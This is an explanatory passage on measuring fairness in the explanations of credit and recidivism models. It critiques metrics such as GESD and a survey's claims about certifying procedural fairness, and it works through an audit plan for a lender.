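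A model that scores men on income and women on employment history can pass a test of whether explanations are equally faithful across groups, as long as the explanations report both accurately. The test can also fail a model that applies the same rules to everyone. For example, two applicants who go on to repay score 64 and 54 at a lender with a cutoff of 52. Income is the most important feature for both and adds 5 points. With an average income instead, they would score 59 and 49. The model would then wrongly refuse the second applicant, so only that applicant's explanation counts as faithful. If one group has more applicants near the cutoff, its explanations will look more faithful.

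Narrowing the outcome gaps doesn't guarantee a narrower quality gap. The researchers trained a network to represent the two groups similarly, with and without the most important feature. The table shows their results on the German credit dataset, in percent or percentage points.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Reweighted regression | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 39.8 | 20.5 | 7.2 |
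| Equal opportunity gap | 31.4 | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| $\Delta_{REF}$ | 4.5 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| $\Delta_{VEF}$ | 8.9 | 16.7 | 12.9 |
| Accuracy | 63.3 | 65.6 | 70.0 |
| AUC | 66.8 | 68.0 | 60.9 |

The outcome gaps shrank and both quality gaps grew, although the quality gaps varied widely across the five runs. The accuracy figure is also suspicious, because approving everyone would be about 70 percent accurate. The new method had a lower AUC than the ordinary network, so it was worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones. Part of the improvement in outcomes may come from approving nearly everyone.

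### Equally stable explanations

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, measure how much a person's explanation changes when the person's data change slightly. They average the SHAP and LIME attributions into one list, $\phi(x)$. Then they add random noise to some features, replace others with a standard value such as the average, and explain the altered person $\tilde x$. The instability, the stability score and the gap between groups are

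$$\Delta(x)=E\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_1,\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},\qquad GESD=|\bar S_1-\bar S_2|.$$

A linear model again makes it easier to see what this detects. Suppose we use SHAP alone, replace each feature by its average with probability $p$, and otherwise add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An average value has an attribution of zero, so

$$\Delta(x)\approx\sum_j|w_j|\,\big(p\,|x_j-\bar x_j|+(1-p)\,0.8\,\sigma\big).$$

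People far from the average therefore get less stable explanations, even though the model has the same weights for everybody. With one feature of weight 1, $p=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, someone half a standard deviation from the average has a stability of 0.86, and someone 1.5 standard deviations away has 0.73. If one group is more spread out than the other, GESD will show a disparity that isn't caused by a double standard. It can also miss a real double standard, because two groups can get equally stable explanations that give different reasons.

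The result also depends on the attribution method. Popoola and Sheppard compared the groups' stability scores for a sample of 100 people from a recidivism dataset. The table gives the p-values for two models.

| Explanation | Logistic regression with reweighted data | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| Both combined | 0.27 | 0.002 |

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard write that SHAP alone found no significant difference ($p=0.96$) but that SHAP and LIME combined did ($p=0.002$). These figures come from different models. For the network, LIME alone had already found the difference. For the regression, combining the methods hid the difference that LIME had found. LIME also relies on random sampling, which may cause some of the instability. An auditor should report each method's results separately instead of averaging them.

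*GESD* also describes a search for network settings that balance AUC, demographic parity and GESD. The chosen networks did not have a lower GESD than the reweighted regression on any of the four datasets. Popoola and Sheppard scored every candidate on a test dataset during the search. If they used the same people's data for the final results, those results are too favorable.

Checking one protected attribute at a time can miss problems in groups defined by several attributes, such as Black women. *MESD* extends the stability measure to these groups, and pulls the estimates for small groups towards the average to reduce noise. A group of $n$ people keeps a fraction $n/(n+\lambda)$ of its difference from the average. With $\lambda=50$, a group of 10 keeps only a sixth, so a serious problem in a small group can look minor. *MESD* also acknowledges that SHAP and LIME are imperfect approximations,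 and that a model with stable explanations may still reason inconsistently.

### Can an audit certify that a model is fair?

Popoola and Sheppard argue in their May 2026 survey that no explanation method applied after training can certify procedural fairness. They define explanations as fair if people with the same task-relevant features get the same distribution of explanations regardless of their group.

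They assume that the explanation method has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, and that the auditor doesn't try every input the model will receive in use. Two models can then give the same outputs for every input the auditor tries but different outputs for others. The explanations for both models will be the same, even though one model may be fair and the other unfair.

Like any test based on examples, an audit can therefore find unfairness, but passing one doesn't prove that a model is fair unless the auditor has tried every possible input. That is feasible for a model with seven yes-or-no features, which has only 128 possible inputs, but not for one with 20 features of ten values each, which has $10^{20}$.

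Popoola and Sheppard overstate the result in places. They define fairness through the explanations, so two models with the same explanation for every person are either both fair or both unfair. Their argument works only if the models differ on people outside the audit, or if "unfair" refers to the model's actual logic. They also say an audit gives a "lower bound" on fairness, but a lower bound would guarantee at least that much fairness, which is the kind of guarantee they say no audit can give.

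One causal argument is that the data can't show what would have happened if a person had belonged to the other group, because each person belongs to only one. This combines two questions that an auditor should keep apart. The first is how the model responds when the recorded sex changes. If the model takes sex as an input, the auditor can test this directly, with no causal assumptions. The second is how a woman's job and income would have differed if she had been a man. The data can't show this. Answering it requires a causal diagram, and so does deciding whether area affects repayment or merely stands in for race.

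Access to the model's internals would remove some of the uncertainty. An auditor can read every rule in a scorecard or small decision tree, and so rule out unexpected behavior on untested inputs. With a large network, access lets the auditor confirm that the audited model is the one in use, but working out the model's logic from its weights is much harder. Popoola and Sheppard agree that internal audits offer stronger guarantees but still need causal assumptions.

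*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) presents a more optimistic view of explanations. It uses the mathematical properties of Shapley values to derive guarantees for fairness audits and to identify the features behind a violation. Those properties hold for a particular model and population, so they don't extend to a different model or to inputs outside the audit.

A lender that enforces fairness during training still has to check whether the training worked. Popoola and Sheppard recommend that high-stakes systems replace explanations computed after training with training that enforces fairness, such as FairX. But they tested FairX by computing explanations for the trained model.

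### Checking the survey against its sources

Several of the survey's descriptions of other work differ from the original papers.

| Subject | In the survey | In the original |
|---|---|---|
| GPF_FAE | The MMD between the groups' explanations | The p-value of a permutation test on the MMD |
| Data used to test GPF_FAE | Includes student and diabetes datasets | Includes the Dutch and KDD census data instead |
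| Explanation penalty | Applies to the protected attribute | Applies to every flagged feature |
| Procedural and outcome fairness | "Genuinely independent" | Often coincide, sometimes conflict |
| High-quality explanations | Those above a fixed threshold | The top $K$ percent |

The error about GPF_FAE could reverse an auditor's verdict. For example, an MMD of 0.02 suggests that the explanations are similar, but an auditor who compared it with the 0.05 threshold for GPF_FAE would fail the model.

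The survey also credits Begley and colleagues with finding that explanations were less reliable for minority patients. This is hard to reconcile with their paper, whose method divides the demographic parity gap among the features. The survey contradicts itself on the central question of certification. Its introduction says that a 2020 paper by Anders and coauthors proved an impossibility result, but a later section says that the paper gave specific constructions and no universal theorem. The argument about untried inputs doesn't depend on which description is right.

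### A worked evaluation plan

The survey recommends a six-step audit that starts with outcome gaps and ends with a study with human participants. The audit doesn't include repeated training or comparisons with simple baselines, and a lender needs both to judge whether a fix has worked.

Take the earlier lender with groups A and B, which scores applicants on income, area and whether a close friend has defaulted. A reviewer accepts income as a reason but rejects area as a proxy, so the lender deletes area and retrains. It has kept back 4,000 applicants, half from each group, whom nobody used for flagging features, training models or choosing settings. Before looking at any results, it writes down how much improvement it expects and how much accuracy it is willing to lose. It then takes these steps:

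1. **Draw fresh matched pairs** from the 4,000 applicants. Match them on income and friends' defaults but not on area, and use the same pairs for the old and new models. Report how close the matches are, and repeat with new draws.
2. **Use a different attribution method** from the one that flagged the feature, such as integrated gradients if SHAP flagged it.
3. **Change the feature directly.** Switch each applicant's area and count the decisions that change. A deleted feature always passes, so do the same for any suspected proxies that remain, avoiding combinations that no real person has.
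4. **Try to predict the group** from the remaining features with a separate model.
5. **Measure the outcome gaps** with margins of error, and say whether the equalized odds gap is a sum or an average.
6. **Measure accuracy and error rates in each group**, including combined groups that are large enough.
7. **Repeat the training** with at least ten random seeds and several splits of the data.
8. **Compare the fix with simple baselines**, such as deleting only the protected attribute (if the model uses it), deleting an unrelated feature, retraining with nothing changed, and approving everyone.

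The next table applies some of these checks to the example, assuming that retraining leaves the weights on the other features unchanged and that the cutoff moves to the new average score.

| Check | Original model | Area deleted | Friend's default deleted | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in area attributions within pairs | 2.4 points | 0 | 2.4 points | 0 |
| Decisions that change when area is switched | 22% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
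| Correct guesses of a person's group from the inputs | 70% | 58% | 70% | 50% |
| Approval rate, group A | 62% | 58% | 62% | 100% |
| Approval rate, group B | 39% | 43% | 38% | 100% |
| Approval gap in percentage points | 23 | 15 | 24 | 0 |

Deleting the friend's default, as a control, hardly changes the results, so the improvement comes from deleting area in particular. A model that approves everyone gets perfect fairness scores, with a GPF_FAE of 1 and an EDiff, GCIG and GESD of 0. You can tell it is useless only from its accuracy, so no fairness score should be used on its own.

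The 8-point fall in the approval gap, measured on 4,000 applicants, has a 95 percent margin of error of about 2 points. With 200 applicants, the size of the German credit test set, the margin would be about 9 points, and the same fall could be due to chance. Single training runs are also unreliable. When Wang and colleagues deleted flagged features on COMPAS, accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 1.1 points, so one run could easily have shown a gain or loss of a full point.

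The lender should also count the applicants whose decisions change. Among the 2,000 applicants in group B, deleting area turns about 152 refusals into approvals and 71 approvals into refusals. In group A, it turns 53 refusals into approvals and 134 approvals into refusals. The lender will find it hard to measure accuracy for the 205 newly approved people, because it refused people like them in the past and has few records of whether they would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of such applicants and wait to see whether they repay before adopting the new model for everyone.

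If the other checks give the same result, the lender can say that area no longer affects its decisions, but not that the groups now fare equally, because a gap of 15 points remains. All of that gap comes from income, since friends' defaults are equally common in both groups. Whether the gap is acceptable depends on whether the reviewer was right to accept income, and further tests of area can't settle that.
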